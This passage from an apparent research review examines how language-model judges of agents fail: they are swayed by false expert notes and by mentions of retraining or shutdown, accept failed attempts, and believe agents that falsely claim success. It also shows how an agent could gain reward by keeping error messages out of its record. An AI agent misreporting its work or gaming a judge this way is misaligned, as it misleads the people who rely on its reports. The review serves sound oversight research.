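| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 34% |
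| Llama 3.1 70B | 67% | 61% |

The gap is smaller for the larger model in each pair, and the same holds for the Gemma and Phi models. Larger models also scored lower when the hint was correct, as expected if part of the smaller models' high score came from agreeing with the hint whether or not it was correct.

The benchmark also has yes-or-no questions in plain form and in negated form, such as "This is not a courts question, correct?" Average accuracy on these was between 52% and 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. Kim and colleagues stress that no model answered every version of the question about any one text correctly, but this was almost inevitable with accuracy so close to chance and at least 54 versions per text. Most models did better when the correct answer was "yes", which suggests a bias towards "yes", although "no" is an ambiguous reply to the negated form.

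In one part of the benchmark, Kim and colleagues put the hint in the instruction to a simulated household robot, and the simulator checked whether each object ended up in the right place. Robots completed 55% of the task on average when the hint was correct and 52% when it was wrong. A misleading instruction can therefore slightly impair an agent's work, but the experiment didn't test whether it would also mislead a model judging the same attempts.

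### A false note to a judge of agents

Judges of agents sometimes receive such suggestions by accident, for example when the prompt includes a reviewer's comment or the verdict of a cheaper model that screened the attempts first. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether such a note still influences a judge that can check the facts itself. Their judges had the full trajectory and tools for inspecting the files, database or web pages involved. In the jacket example, such a judge could check the basket.

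The attempts came from five datasets of programming, database, file-management, terminal and web-research tasks, each with a separate way of establishing the correct verdict. Each judge first assessed an attempt three times without a note, and the majority verdict counted. It then did the same with a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the attempt and confidently reached the opposite verdict.

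Across all five datasets in Brown and colleagues' paper, 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's initially correct verdicts became wrong, compared with 24% for Qwen3-235B, 28% for GPT-OSS-120B and 38% for Claude Opus 4.7 (percentages calculated from the paper's counts). The rates for single datasets range from 3% to 77%, but the highest comes from only 47 database tasks.

Sonnet's low figure needs a caveat because Sonnet itself produced the attempts in two of the five datasets, and most of its correct verdicts come from those two. On the other three datasets its rate was 21%, about half of Opus's 40%.

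A judge's accuracy without a note poorly predicted how it would respond to one. Opus was the most accurate of the four judges without a note, at 76%, but its accuracy would fall to 47%, the lowest of the four, if a false note accompanied every attempt it had judged correctly. Averaged over the judges and datasets, the confident expert's note overturned 31% of correct verdicts, and even a note from someone who admitted to only skimming the attempt overturned 11%.

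### Which notes have the most influence?

Brown and colleagues used another task to compare notes because a pass-or-fail verdict is too coarse to show small differences between them. They showed Sonnet failed attempts with a list of seven or nine types of error, and Sonnet marked each type as present or absent. The note claimed that all the types were present. Sonnet marked some types absent when it saw no note, and the effect is the percentage of those types that it marked present when it saw one, so 100% would mean that Sonnet accepted the entire claim.

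| What changed | Version of the note | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claim or request | States that the attempt has these errors | 65% |
| | Tells the judge to treat the attempt as having them | 46% |
| | Says an expert flagged them and they need checking | 22% |
| Source | Domain expert | 80% |
| | Reviewer | 69% |
| | No source | 62% |
| | Automated checker | 54% |
| | Earlier language model judge | 38% |
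| Certainty | "Definitely" | 62% |
| | "Likely" | 41% |
| | "Possibly" | 22% |
| Position | System prompt | 77% |
| | User message after the trajectory | 66% |
| | Assistant message after the trajectory | 43% |

Asking the judge to check for the errors had about a third of the effect of plainly asserting that they were present. This smaller effect may have occurred because the request also mentioned that an expert had flagged the errors. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as irrelevant text of the same length.

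The ranking of sources is plausible, but the exact differences between them are not reliable. A domain expert's assertion had an effect of 65% in one part of the experiment and 80% in another with different wording. That gap is about as large as the one between the reviewer and the automated checker.

The note's effect also depended on where it appeared, and was strongest in the system prompt, which holds the judge's general instructions. Repeating the note in 25 assistant messages throughout the trajectory had no more effect than including it in a single one at the end. This is relevant to detectors such as the one in OpenWebRL, which reads the agent's final answer, where the agent may claim success. But the assistant messages in this experiment relayed an expert's verdict, so the result doesn't show how much weight a judge gives to an agent's own claim.

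All of these comparisons use a single judge, Sonnet, and only failed attempts. The error types have no independent answer key, so some of the extra marks may have been correct. The experiment therefore measures how much a note changes Sonnet's marks, but not how often the note misleads Sonnet.

### Is it wrong to believe an expert?

Brown and colleagues call the effect confirmation bias and say the note has no bearing on the correct verdict, because they wrote it to contradict whatever the judge had decided before. But the judge isn't given this information, and its input presents the note as the view of a confident domain expert who has examined the attempt, which would ordinarily count as evidence.

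A note suggesting the outcome may even be good evidence. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time, an expert is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When the two disagree, the expert is right 75% of the time, so the judge should usually defer to the expert. In the experiment, the note was wrong every time the judge had been right, which made it wrong about three-quarters of the time. A judge that trusts experts to a sensible degree would do badly under those conditions. A reasonable reader would also trust a domain expert more than an earlier language model, and "definitely" more than "possibly", as the judge did.

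The defence fails when the judge has already seen enough to settle the question, because an expert's opinion shouldn't outweigh direct evidence. In one database task, Sonnet confirmed that all 200 customer records were present with the required values. Without the note, it judged the attempt a success with 0.99 confidence. With the note, it ran similar checks and acknowledged that the evidence strongly indicated success, but deferred to the expert and judged the attempt a failure.

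Brown and colleagues had three language models classify the harmful changes of verdict by cause. The classifiers found that the judge had reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it in 67% of Sonnet's cases and 75% of Opus's. The smaller judges more often stopped investigating early or invented a reason for the new verdict, such as a requirement that the task never stated. Opus was one of the three classifiers, so the exact shares should be read with some caution. More investigation didn't make the two Claude judges more stable, and their verdicts changed slightly more often in runs where they took more steps.

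On four of the five datasets, a false claim of failure harmed the judges' verdicts more than a false claim of success, so the judges were not generally more likely to accept success than failure.

| Dataset | Successes failed after a claim of failure | Failures passed after a claim of success |
|---|---|---|
| Database tasks | 61% | 34% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| File management | 50% | 18% |
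| Terminal tasks | 28% | 5% |
| Programming (SWE-Bench-Verified) | 21% | 36% |

If the judge's verdicts were used as a reward, this would produce more false negatives than false positives in most of these settings. The exception is the programming set, where the attempts often include passing tests that the agent ran itself. Brown and colleagues suggest that a passing test may make a judge's verdict of success harder to change, but they didn't check this.

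### When the verdict has consequences

A prompt can also influence a judge without suggesting either answer. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told judges how their verdicts would affect the model that wrote the text. Three open-weight models labelled 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. The responses included plainly safe answers, refusals, overtly harmful answers and borderline ones that presented harmful details as general knowledge.

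In the control condition, the system prompt described the judge only as a helpful AI assistant. In the other conditions, it added that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, or that high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of users. The responses and the question stayed the same.

The largest shift on the two safety benchmarks was 9.8 percentage points. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 labelled 33.1% of one set of borderline responses unsafe in the control condition, but only 23.3% when its prompt included a sentence saying that high scores would lead to wide deployment. Gupta and colleagues had expected that sentence to make judges stricter, because it described a reward for high scores, while the other two sentences described a penalty for low ones.

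The typical shift was much smaller. The paper reports an average of 2.2 to 3.5 points across both safety benchmarks, depending on the judge and the sentence, but its full results for those benchmarks average only 0.3 to 2.6 points. The paper also counts 58 of 72 combinations of judge, sentence, benchmark and response type as lenient, but that count includes combinations with no change. In the full results, 46 combinations became more lenient, 10 stayed the same and 16 became stricter. Most of the increase in leniency came from one benchmark, HarmBench.

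Softer verdicts weren't always worse. In the control condition, one judge wrongly labelled 10% of HarmBench's plainly safe responses unsafe. Adding any of the three sentences reduced this error rate to 7.3%. The measure is also a net change, so it would show no effect if a sentence made some verdicts softer and as many others stricter.

The design leaves some doubt about whether the consequences caused the shift. Each added sentence also flagged important context and described a formal evaluation, and no condition added a similar sentence without consequences. Any such preamble might make these judges a little more lenient, which would explain why threats and rewards had the same effect. Gupta and colleagues suggest instead that models avoid conflict when consequences are mentioned, whether those are threats or rewards.

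They also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had taken the consequences into account. They found none in 4,560 judgments and concluded that reading a judge's reasoning can't reveal this bias. But a count of zero is suspicious, because the search terms included ordinary words such as "production" and "consequence", which would probably appear by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful requests. The search may not have worked, and someone would have to read a sample of the reasoning to find out.

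## What errors do success detectors for agents make?

In most tests on agents, success detectors are too generous. Most of the models tested accept about nine in ten real successes, but the weaker ones also accept about half of the failures. A few detectors instead reject too many real successes. In nearly every test, the only question is whether the agent succeeded, so the generous verdicts could come from leniency, a bias towards answering "yes", or not noticing what went wrong.

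### Three judges and about 1,300 attempts

The most detailed evidence comes from Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*. They collected one agent's attempts at the 910 tasks of VisualWebArena, which use imitation shopping, classified advert and forum websites, and a second agent's attempts at the 369 tasks of OSWorld, which use ordinary desktop software. The web agent succeeded on 47% of its tasks and the desktop agent on 22%.

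Each judge received the task and the full sequence of screenshots and actions, but not the agent's written reasoning. It explained its thinking and then chose SUCCESS, PARTIAL SUCCESS or FAILURE. A program converted SUCCESS to 1 and the other two labels to 0. The correct verdicts came from scripts that inspect the state of the website or computer. Andrade and colleagues repaired many of the VisualWebArena scripts, which raised agreement with human labels on a separate set of attempts from 85% to 98%.

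They tested 14 models this way. A weak, a middling and a strong judge did as follows.

| Judge | Successes accepted (true positive rate) | Failures caught (true negative rate) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% | 40% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 78% | 81% |

GPT-4.1 Mini has the highest true positive rate (recall) of the three judges, but this rate doesn't measure how many failures a judge accepts. On OSWorld, GPT-4.1 Mini accepts 99% of successes and 51% of failures. Because failures outnumber successes by more than three to one, about 65% of the attempts it accepts are failures. The share is 57% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 36% for GPT-5 (all three shares are calculated from the paper's rates). Andrade and colleagues call this tendency to approve flawed attempts "agreement bias".

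Under the threshold model from signal detection theory, the three judges seem to differ more in how readily they output "success" than in how well they distinguish success from failure. Their rates give thresholds $c$ of about −1.0, −0.7 and −0.15, while the distance between the two curves grows only from 1.5 to 1.9. These figures are rough because the rates average two benchmarks. Still, Gemini 2.5 Flash has almost the same threshold as the two invented judges under the success question, so it could resemble either of them.

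### Which failures do they miss?

The ordinary judge wrongly accepted one attempt that closely resembles the case of the unbought jacket. The user wanted to buy the cheapest deodorant with the word "killer" on its packaging. The agent searched, put the first result in the basket and stopped, without comparing prices or checking out. The judge wrote that the agent had completed every necessary step.

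Success detectors catch obvious failures more easily. On OSWorld, three judges caught on average 89% of the failures that took more than 30 steps, but only 41% of those that ended within ten. In long attempts, the agent had usually gone badly wrong, for example by repeatedly opening irrelevant programs. Only 2% of long attempts succeeded, compared with 54% of short ones.

Failures by stronger agents are also harder to detect. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 63% of the failures of web agents built on GPT-4o or the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only 47% of the failures of an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash itself. Bias toward its own output can't fully explain this gap, because Gemini 2.0 Flash also caught a smaller share of the Gemini 2.5 Flash agent's failures (28%) than of the GPT-4o agent's (42%). A detector that passes its tests on a weak agent may therefore do worse as that agent improves.

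Asking the judge several times doesn't help. Andrade and colleagues sampled eight replies about each web attempt, and only 48% of the replies about failed attempts were correct, so a majority vote mostly repeats the judge's usual mistake.

### Two labels or three?

On VisualWebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 36% of failures when the prompt offered only SUCCESS and FAILURE, and 47% when it also offered PARTIAL SUCCESS. It accepted 90% of successes with either prompt. On OSWorld, it caught 61% of failures with two labels and 63% with three. With three labels, it caught about 53 more failed attempts on VisualWebArena but only about six more on OSWorld, where the difference could easily be chance.

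The definitions in the prompt may explain the larger gap. SUCCESS means that the agent did everything necessary, PARTIAL SUCCESS that it did most of it, and FAILURE that its steps were mostly incorrect. The two-label version drops PARTIAL SUCCESS without changing the other two definitions, so some attempts fit neither label. A judge that has to pick one for an attempt like the one with the deodorant may choose SUCCESS even if it doesn't think the agent finished the task.

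Most of the gain probably comes from scoring PARTIAL SUCCESS as 0. Andrade and colleagues say that the middle label lets the judge "offload" attempts it would otherwise have called successes. If the program had scored PARTIAL SUCCESS as 1, those attempts would have counted as accepted.

The paper doesn't report how many failures the judge labeled "partial success" in this comparison. Across a larger set of prompts, the judge gave that label to about 6% of attempts on average, which would be about 55 of the 910 web tasks. That is close to the 53 extra failures, but the two figures come from different sets of prompts, so the match is only suggestive.

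A fairer test would keep two labels and define FAILURE as anything short of full completion. Andrade and colleagues report no results for such a prompt, so we can't tell how much of the 36% figure comes from the judge's leniency and how much from the gap in the definitions.

### Do any of the 28 templates ask about failure?

Andrade and colleagues also tried 28 scoring templates, including verbal labels, scores from 1 to 10, numbered options and true-or-false statements. They rephrased the criteria, changed the sentence structure, and shuffled or reversed the order. The judge's answers still clustered at the favourable end, and it rarely chose "uncertain", even for ambiguous attempts.

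None of the seven example templates printed in the paper includes a separate question about whether the agent failed. The closest is the true-or-false template, which lists five statements about the attempt. One is that the agent did everything necessary, and another is that its steps were mostly incorrect and it didn't accomplish the task. A judge strongly biased towards answering "true" might affirm both.

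The judge marks all five statements in a single reply, and the success and failure statements can't both be true but can both be false, because two kinds of partial success lie between them. This is therefore still not the paired test described earlier. The published averages also don't show how often the judge affirmed the failure statement. Reversing the order of the criteria isn't the paired test either, because it only moves SUCCESS to a different place in the list, and the judge still has to affirm the same thing.

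Andrade and colleagues distinguish agreement bias from the effects of phrasing and position, mainly because it persisted through all these changes. They also distinguish it from a model's preference for its own writing, because it appeared when the judge and agent came from different model families and when the judge saw no text that the agent had written directly.

This is good evidence against a simple preference for the word "yes", because a judge that chooses SUCCESS or gives a score of 9 never says "yes". It is weaker evidence against the form of acquiescence in which a judge affirms whatever the prompt proposes. Nearly all the printed templates ask how far the agent's work was correct, so affirming the proposal also means approving the work, and rewording the request in the same direction can't separate the two. In Huang's moral dilemmas, GPT-5.6 Luna's tendency to affirm appeared most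 clearly when letters replaced "yes" and "no", so neutral labels don't prevent it.

Leniency seems the more natural explanation for the three-label results, because that prompt doesn't single out one claim for the judge to accept or deny. But some false positives may involve no bias. In one web task, both the agent and the judge miscounted the objects in a picture, and even a strict judge will accept an attempt if it can't see the error.

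### Writing down the standard first

Andrade and colleagues' remedy, Self-Grounded Verification, splits the judgment into two calls. In the first, the model receives the task and the opening screenshot, but none of the agent's actions, and describes how people usually do such a task. In the second, it receives that description and the full trajectory, and judges whether the agent succeeded.

For the deodorant task, the list from the first call included sorting the products by price and proceeding to checkout. With this list in the prompt, the judge detected that the agent hadn't checked the packaging or looked for the cheapest product, and labeled the attempt PARTIAL SUCCESS. The attempt scored 0 only because the rule for converting labels into numbers counts PARTIAL SUCCESS as 0.

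| Judge | Successes accepted, ordinary → two-step | Failures caught, ordinary → two-step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% → 92% | 40% → 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% → 88% | 55% → 76% |
| GPT-5 | 86% → 85% | 78% → 87% |

The description helps mainly when the model writes it in a separate call from the verdict. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both in one reply, it caught 49% of web failures, barely more than the ordinary judge's 47%. Splitting the same prompt into two calls raised the figure to 67%, and a dedicated prompt for the first call raised it to 71%. Andrade and colleagues say a model that can already see the attempt tends to write a standard that fits it. Giving the ordinary judge a web search tool didn't help (44%).

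The method mainly makes Gemini 2.5 Flash a stricter judge. It raises the model's threshold from −0.7 to about −0.2 but increases the distance between the curves only from 1.7 to 1.9.

Another experiment supports this reading. Andrade and colleagues scored each attempt by the share of eight replies that were SUCCESS, then used 605 labelled attempts to choose a better cut-off for accepting an attempt. Accuracy on the remaining web tasks rose from 65% to 72%, compared with 76% for the two-step method. A stricter cut-off alone therefore produced much of the two-step method's gain, although the two-step method needs no labels and only one verdict per attempt.

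Stricter judges reject some real successes, though a few of these are disputable. In one task, the agent had to buy the cheapest canvas print with grapes from a certain category. It searched and bought the first suitable result. The script and the ordinary judge accepted the attempt, but the two-step judge rejected it because the record didn't show that the print was the cheapest in the category.

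Andrade and colleagues defend such verdicts by arguing that buying the first result won't work in general. That is a reason to discourage the method, but the user asked only for the cheapest print. A description of how people usually do a task may make the judge focus on the agent's method, even though the judge is instructed to assess completion.

### Do better verdicts help the agent?

Andrade and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge in three further experiments. In the first, a web agent received a verdict after each attempt, wrote a reflection on what had gone well or badly, and tried the task again with its reflections in the prompt. With correct verdicts from the scripts, its success rate rose by up to 21 percentage points over three rounds. With the ordinary judge, it soon levelled off after a very small gain; an agent is unlikely to change its approach when told that a failed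 attempt succeeded. With the two-step judge, it rose by up to 10.4 points.

In the other two experiments, the judge intervened while the agent was still working. On VisualWebArena, it checked the attempt whenever the agent tried to stop, and sent written feedback if it judged the task incomplete. On OSWorld, it checked every five steps. In the robot simulation, a robot had to insert an L-shaped piece into a base and hang a tool on it. The judge checked the scene every 20 time steps and could make the robot replan its movements.

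| Result | No judge | Ordinary judge | Two-step judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena tasks completed | 45% | 46% | 54% |
| OSWorld tasks completed | 22% | 24% | 27% |
| Robot: at least one of two subtasks | 68% | 78% | 72% |
| Robot: both subtasks | 24% | 16% | 32% |

The web and desktop results are averages of three runs. The two-step judge used 2.2 times the tokens of the unaided web agent, compared with 1.5 times for the ordinary judge. It also provided written criticism, so its advantage may depend partly on useful advice and not only on more accurate verdicts.

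The two-step judge's false negatives did surprisingly little harm on web tasks. It wrongly rejected the agent's work on 7.4% of tasks, but the agent still ended with a correct result on 6.6% and a wrong one on only 0.8%. After a rejection, the agent often just checked its answer again. An agent in training can't recover from a wrong verdict this way.

The ordinary judge seemed to help the robot start the task but cut full success by a third, though differences of this size could be chance. Each percentage comes from 50 trials, in which the robot completed both subtasks 12 times without a judge, 8 times with the ordinary judge and 16 times with the two-step judge.

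The two robot prompts also define failure in different words. In one published example, the two-step judge declared a failure at time step 0 of 700 because the piece wasn't yet in its hole. So some of the judge's extra interventions may reflect strictness rather than better judgment.

### When the agent says it has finished

Andrade and colleagues withheld most of the agent's own words from their judges. But a customer-service agent ends by telling the customer what it has done, and that message may be false. For example, an airline agent might announce a $686 refund when the database has no record of one. Advani (2026) calls this false success in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. It accounted for 616 of 1,730 failures in tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated airline, retail and telecom support.

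Advani gave 295 of these conversations to five models, split roughly equally among false successes, real successes and failures that the agent had admitted. The models received the messages, the agent's commands to the company's systems and the results of those commands. They marked the statement that the agent had completed the task as true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 1.

Advani also tried removing the agent's last message, removing everything the agent had said, adding a checklist and requiring a turn-by-turn review. Three of the models also judged the conversations with the benchmark's specification of the correct actions included in the prompt.

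Advani reports the results as AUROC, the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best combination of judge and prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the last message, scored 0.640. The same model scored 0.576 on the full conversation and 0.632 when it was also given the specification.

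AUROC depends only on how a judge ranks the conversations, so adding the same amount of approval to every conversation doesn't change it. These low scores therefore show that the judges could hardly tell the two groups apart, which is a different fault from leaning towards "yes" or "success". On the threshold model's scale, an AUROC of 0.64 corresponds to a distance of about 0.5 between the curves, far below the 1.5 to 1.9 of the web and desktop judges. Part of that difference arises because Advani's comparison leaves out failures that the agent admitted, which are easier to spot.

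Advani's explanation is that judges take confident closing language as proof of completion, and a small experiment supports this. GPT-4o rewrote only the last messages of 50 admitted failures so that they claimed success. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 of the 45 conversations that originally contained an explicit admission. The agent's own claim, which Brown and colleagues did not test with their false notes, was thus enough to change about a quarter of each judge's verdicts on these conversations.

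Confident closing language can't be the whole explanation, though. Removing the last message improved four of the five judges by no more than 0.08 and made DeepSeek-R1 slightly worse. If confident endings were the main obstacle, removing them should have helped much more.

Advani lists three phrasings of the question: a neutral one, one warning that agents sometimes claim completion without having acted, and "Task complete?" All three ask about completion rather than failure. The paper gives no separate score for each phrasing and reports only that none took a judge above 0.65. Even identical scores wouldn't rule out an effect of wording. The warning could have made a judge reject twice as many conversations without changing its AUROC, as long as the judge still ranked the conversations in the same order.

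The study also tested judges on 200 attempts from AppWorld, where agents use personal apps through code. All 200 attempts failed, and the score measured whether judges rated false claims of success as more suspicious than admitted failures. The best judge reached only 0.54. This shows little about how well judges tell success from failure, because a judge that correctly answered "no" to "did the agent complete the task?" every time would still have scored 0.5.

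### Judges of robots, and judges that reject too much

Detectors make the same generous errors on robot videos when the outcome is hard to see. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 detectors on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. Three-quarters of the failures were not staged. The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 77%.

The detectors did well when success depended on which object had moved, but did little better than chance when it depended on physical contact, as with a peg that stops just short of its hole. None exceeded 60% on assembly tasks that depend heavily on contact. Navasardyan and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that the models tended to predict success when the evidence was ambiguous. More reasoning didn't fix this, and wrong verdicts tended to come with longer reasoning than correct ones.

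Cropping the recording to the part of the scene that decides the outcome raised the strongest detector's balanced accuracy by a little over 2 points. Poor vision therefore causes some of the errors, but most remained after cropping.

Detectors can also err towards reporting failure. Two of the five detectors trained specifically to spot robot failures answered "failure" almost regardless of what the video showed. All five scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest.

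In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge that saw only the customer's goal and the customer-support agent's final answer also had a high false-alarm rate (33%), although its prompt said that being unable to verify something isn't evidence of a fault. The prompt described the task as auditing the agent and listed faults to choose from, with "none" for a correct attempt.

A tendency to affirm whatever the question asks about would explain why judges that look for success find too much of it, while a judge that looks for faults finds too many. But the auditing judge also saw far less of the attempt than Andrade and colleagues' judges did, and the missing evidence alone might have led it to report too many faults. The comparison can't separate the effect of the question's direction from the effect of the amount of evidence.

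### The missing test

No published study appears to have asked the same detector both a success question and a failure question about the same agent trajectories, though two projects come close.

In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a judge answers four questions about each web attempt: whether the agent went round in circles, whether it caused unintended side effects, how efficiently it worked and, finally, whether it succeeded. The order is meant to make the judge consider problems before it decides. A "yes" to either of the first two questions counts against the agent, while a "yes" to the last counts in its favor. But neither of the first two is the opposite of the success question, since an agent can go round in circles and still finish the task.

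In *MM-SystemOneBias*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) include yes-or-no judgments of web and robot attempts in a much larger benchmark. They focus on decision models, which, like RoboJev, return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. They changed the rating scale and the options' order and labels, and added irrelevant text, other people's verdicts or descriptions of the images, but they did not reverse the question.

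Their results do add to the evidence that suggestion can sway verdicts. Across all tasks, decision models abandoned 20% of their correct answers when shown someone else's wrong verdict, and the general-purpose models from which most of them were built abandoned 43%. When the added text misdescribed the scene, decision models abandoned 23% of their correct verdicts on robot attempts and gave the answer the text implied.

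The missing test would be fairly easy to run because labelled attempts already exist. Researchers could ask Gemini 2.5 Flash "did the agent fail?" about Andrade and colleagues' trajectories, defining failure as anything short of full completion. If the model is lenient towards agents, it should again accept about 94% of successes and 45% of failures. If it instead says yes to true and false claims at those same rates, it should accept only 55% of successes and 6% of failures.

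The predictions are so far apart that a few dozen labelled attempts would be enough to distinguish them, and a mixture of the two biases would give a result in between. Researchers would also have to ask the success question again in the same yes-or-no form, because the existing rates come from a prompt with three labels.

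## What does a wording-dependent reward do to an agent in training?

If a judge's mistakes depend only on whether the attempt succeeded, reinforcement learning on its verdicts still pushes the agent towards success, but more weakly. For the yes-leaning judge in the 100-trajectory example, the success question and the failure question weaken that push equally. The two wordings have different effects when the developer filters attempts, the training method rescales rewards, or the judge's mistakes depend on how the agent behaves.

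### The average reward and its gradient

Let $p$ be the share of attempts that succeed, $a$ the share of failures the judge accepts, and $b$ the share of successes it rejects. The reward $R$ is 1 for an accepted attempt and 0 for a rejected one. Successes add $p(1-b)$ to the average reward and failures add $(1-p)a$, so

$$E[R] = p(1-b) + (1-p)a = a + (1-a-b)p.$$

Reinforcement learning changes the agent's parameters, $\theta$, in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. This direction is the policy gradient. If $a$ and $b$ stay fixed while the agent's behaviour changes, only $p$ depends on $\theta$, and

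$$\nabla_\theta E[R] = (1-a-b)\,\nabla_\theta p.$$

The imperfect judge gives a gradient in the same direction as a perfect judge's, $\nabla_\theta p$, but scaled by $1-a-b$. This factor is Youden's index, $J$, which is the true positive rate minus the share of failures accepted. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive the same scaling for models that answer mathematics problems.

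Under the success question, the yes-leaning judge has $a = 0.40$ and $b = 0.05$. Under the failure question the two rates swap, so $J$ is 0.55 in both cases. If the agent really succeeds 40% of the time, its average reward is 0.62 under the success question and 0.27 under the failure question. However, a one-percentage-point increase in real success raises the average reward by 0.0055 under either wording.

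The wording makes no difference to the lenient judge's rewards, while a judge that leans towards "no" is stricter under the success question.

A negative $J$ reverses the gradient. Suppose a developer switches to the failure question but forgets to change the program that gives a reward of 1 for "yes". The yes-leaning judge then rewards 95% of failures and 40% of successes, so $J$ is −0.55 and training steers the agent towards failing.

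### Filtering

Developers also use verdicts to choose attempts for an agent to imitate. The quality of that training set depends on the share of accepted attempts that are real successes:

$$\text{share of real successes} = \frac{(1-b)p}{a + (1-a-b)p}.$$

For the yes-leaning judge, the two wordings produce very different sets from 1,000 attempts.

| True success rate | Question | Attempts accepted | Real successes among them | Share |
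|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Success | 620 | 380 | 61% |
| 40% | Failure | 270 | 240 | 89% |
| 5% | Success | 428 | 48 | 11% |
| 5% | Failure | 78 | 30 | 39% |

The stricter wording produces the cleaner set, but at a 5% success rate it discards 20 of the 50 real successes, which a developer with few attempts may need.

Filtering multiplies the odds of success by $(1-b)/a$, which is 2.4 for the success question and 12 for the failure question. If an agent copied the accepted set perfectly after each round of filtering and made new attempts for the next, its success rate would rise from 5% to 88% in two rounds with the failure question, but would take six rounds to pass 88% with the success question. No real agent copies so faithfully, and the error rates would be unlikely to stay fixed for six rounds, but the calculation shows how much two wordings with the same $J$ can differ in their effect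 on training.

### Dividing by the spread of rewards

GRPO, the method OpenWebRL uses, turns rewards into advantages by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction removes the constant $a$, but the division makes the advantages depend on the wording again.

In a large group, the standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is the share of attempts the judge accepts. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average advantage of a successful attempt then exceeds that of a failed one by

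$$\frac{J}{\sigma} = \frac{1-a-b}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

At a true success rate of 5%, this gap is 1.11 under the success question and 2.06 under the failure question. Under the failure question, the judge accepts so few attempts that the spread is small, and dividing by a small spread makes the gap larger. Under the success question, the judge accepts 43% of the attempts, mostly by mistake, and the spread is nearly as large as it can be. At a success rate of 40%, the gaps are 1.13 and 1.24. They are equal at 50%, and above that the success question has the larger gap. An agent that starts out failing would therefore learn faster from the failure question until it succeeded half the time, and faster from the success question after that.

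Real groups are small, which complicates the comparison. With five attempts per group and a 5% success rate, about two-thirds of the groups under the failure question contain no accepted attempt, so a system like OpenWebRL discards them. Under the success question it discards only 8%. A perfect judge would give every attempt the same reward in 77% of the groups, so the lower discard rate does not show that training is more efficient. About three-quarters of the groups kept under the success question contain no real success, so every difference in reward within them is an error.

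If discarded groups count as zero, the push towards success averages 1.06 per group under the failure question and 0.95 under the success question. This difference is much smaller than the large-group formula gives. Among surviving groups alone, the average is 3.2 under the failure question and 1.0 under the success question. The effect of the wording therefore depends on whether the system replaces discarded groups with new ones.

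### When the wording varies across tasks

A set of tasks may mix the two kinds of question by accident. A template such as "Did the agent successfully {task}?" inserts the task's wording into the question, and some tasks require the agent to avoid something, such as subscribing to the newsletter when ordering a jacket.

With the yes-leaning judge, the share of accepted attempts is 35 percentage points higher for tasks that use the success question, whatever the agent's real success rate. GRPO removes this difference in average reward because it compares only attempts at the same task. But the spread of rewards within a group still differs, so the wording affects how much each task counts in training. When successes are rare, each surviving group with the failure question changes the agent more than one with the success question.

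If the training method compares rewards across tasks instead, attempts at tasks judged with a success question look better than average and attempts at tasks judged with a failure question look worse, regardless of what the agent did. Because the agent doesn't choose its task, these false signals cancel out over many attempts. Until then they add noise, and any single update may reinforce useless behaviour on one kind of task and discourage sensible behaviour on the other.

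This cancellation doesn't happen with filtering. With equal numbers of attempts at each kind of task and a 5% success rate, 85% of the accepted attempts would come from tasks where the judge is asked whether the agent succeeded. If those were mostly shopping tasks, the agent would train largely on shopping attempts, most of which had failed.

The worst case is when the question's wording depends on the agent's own behaviour. Suppose a program asks the failure question whenever the record contains an error message, and the success question otherwise. A failed attempt then has a 5% chance of acceptance if an error message appears and a 40% chance if it doesn't. The agent could get more reward by keeping error messages out of the record, without completing any more tasks.

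### Do random errors only slow training down?

Rad and colleagues predict that if the judge's errors are random and $J$ is positive, training approaches the same final accuracy as with a perfect judge but takes longer, roughly twice as long when $J$ is 0.5. They predict that training doesn't improve the model when $J$ is zero and makes it worse when $J$ is negative.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write Python programs. They took the correct verdicts from unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs, and flipped those verdicts at chosen rates. They trained on 10,239 problems with eight attempts per group and repeated each setting five times. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems.

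| Failures accepted | Successes rejected | $J$ | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of $J$ had the predicted effect. The claim about final accuracy remains open, because the runs stopped after 1,410 updates, while the noisy runs were still behind. That claim also depends on the training method. Many developers add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and according to Rad and colleagues' analysis, noise then lowers final accuracy as well as slowing learning.

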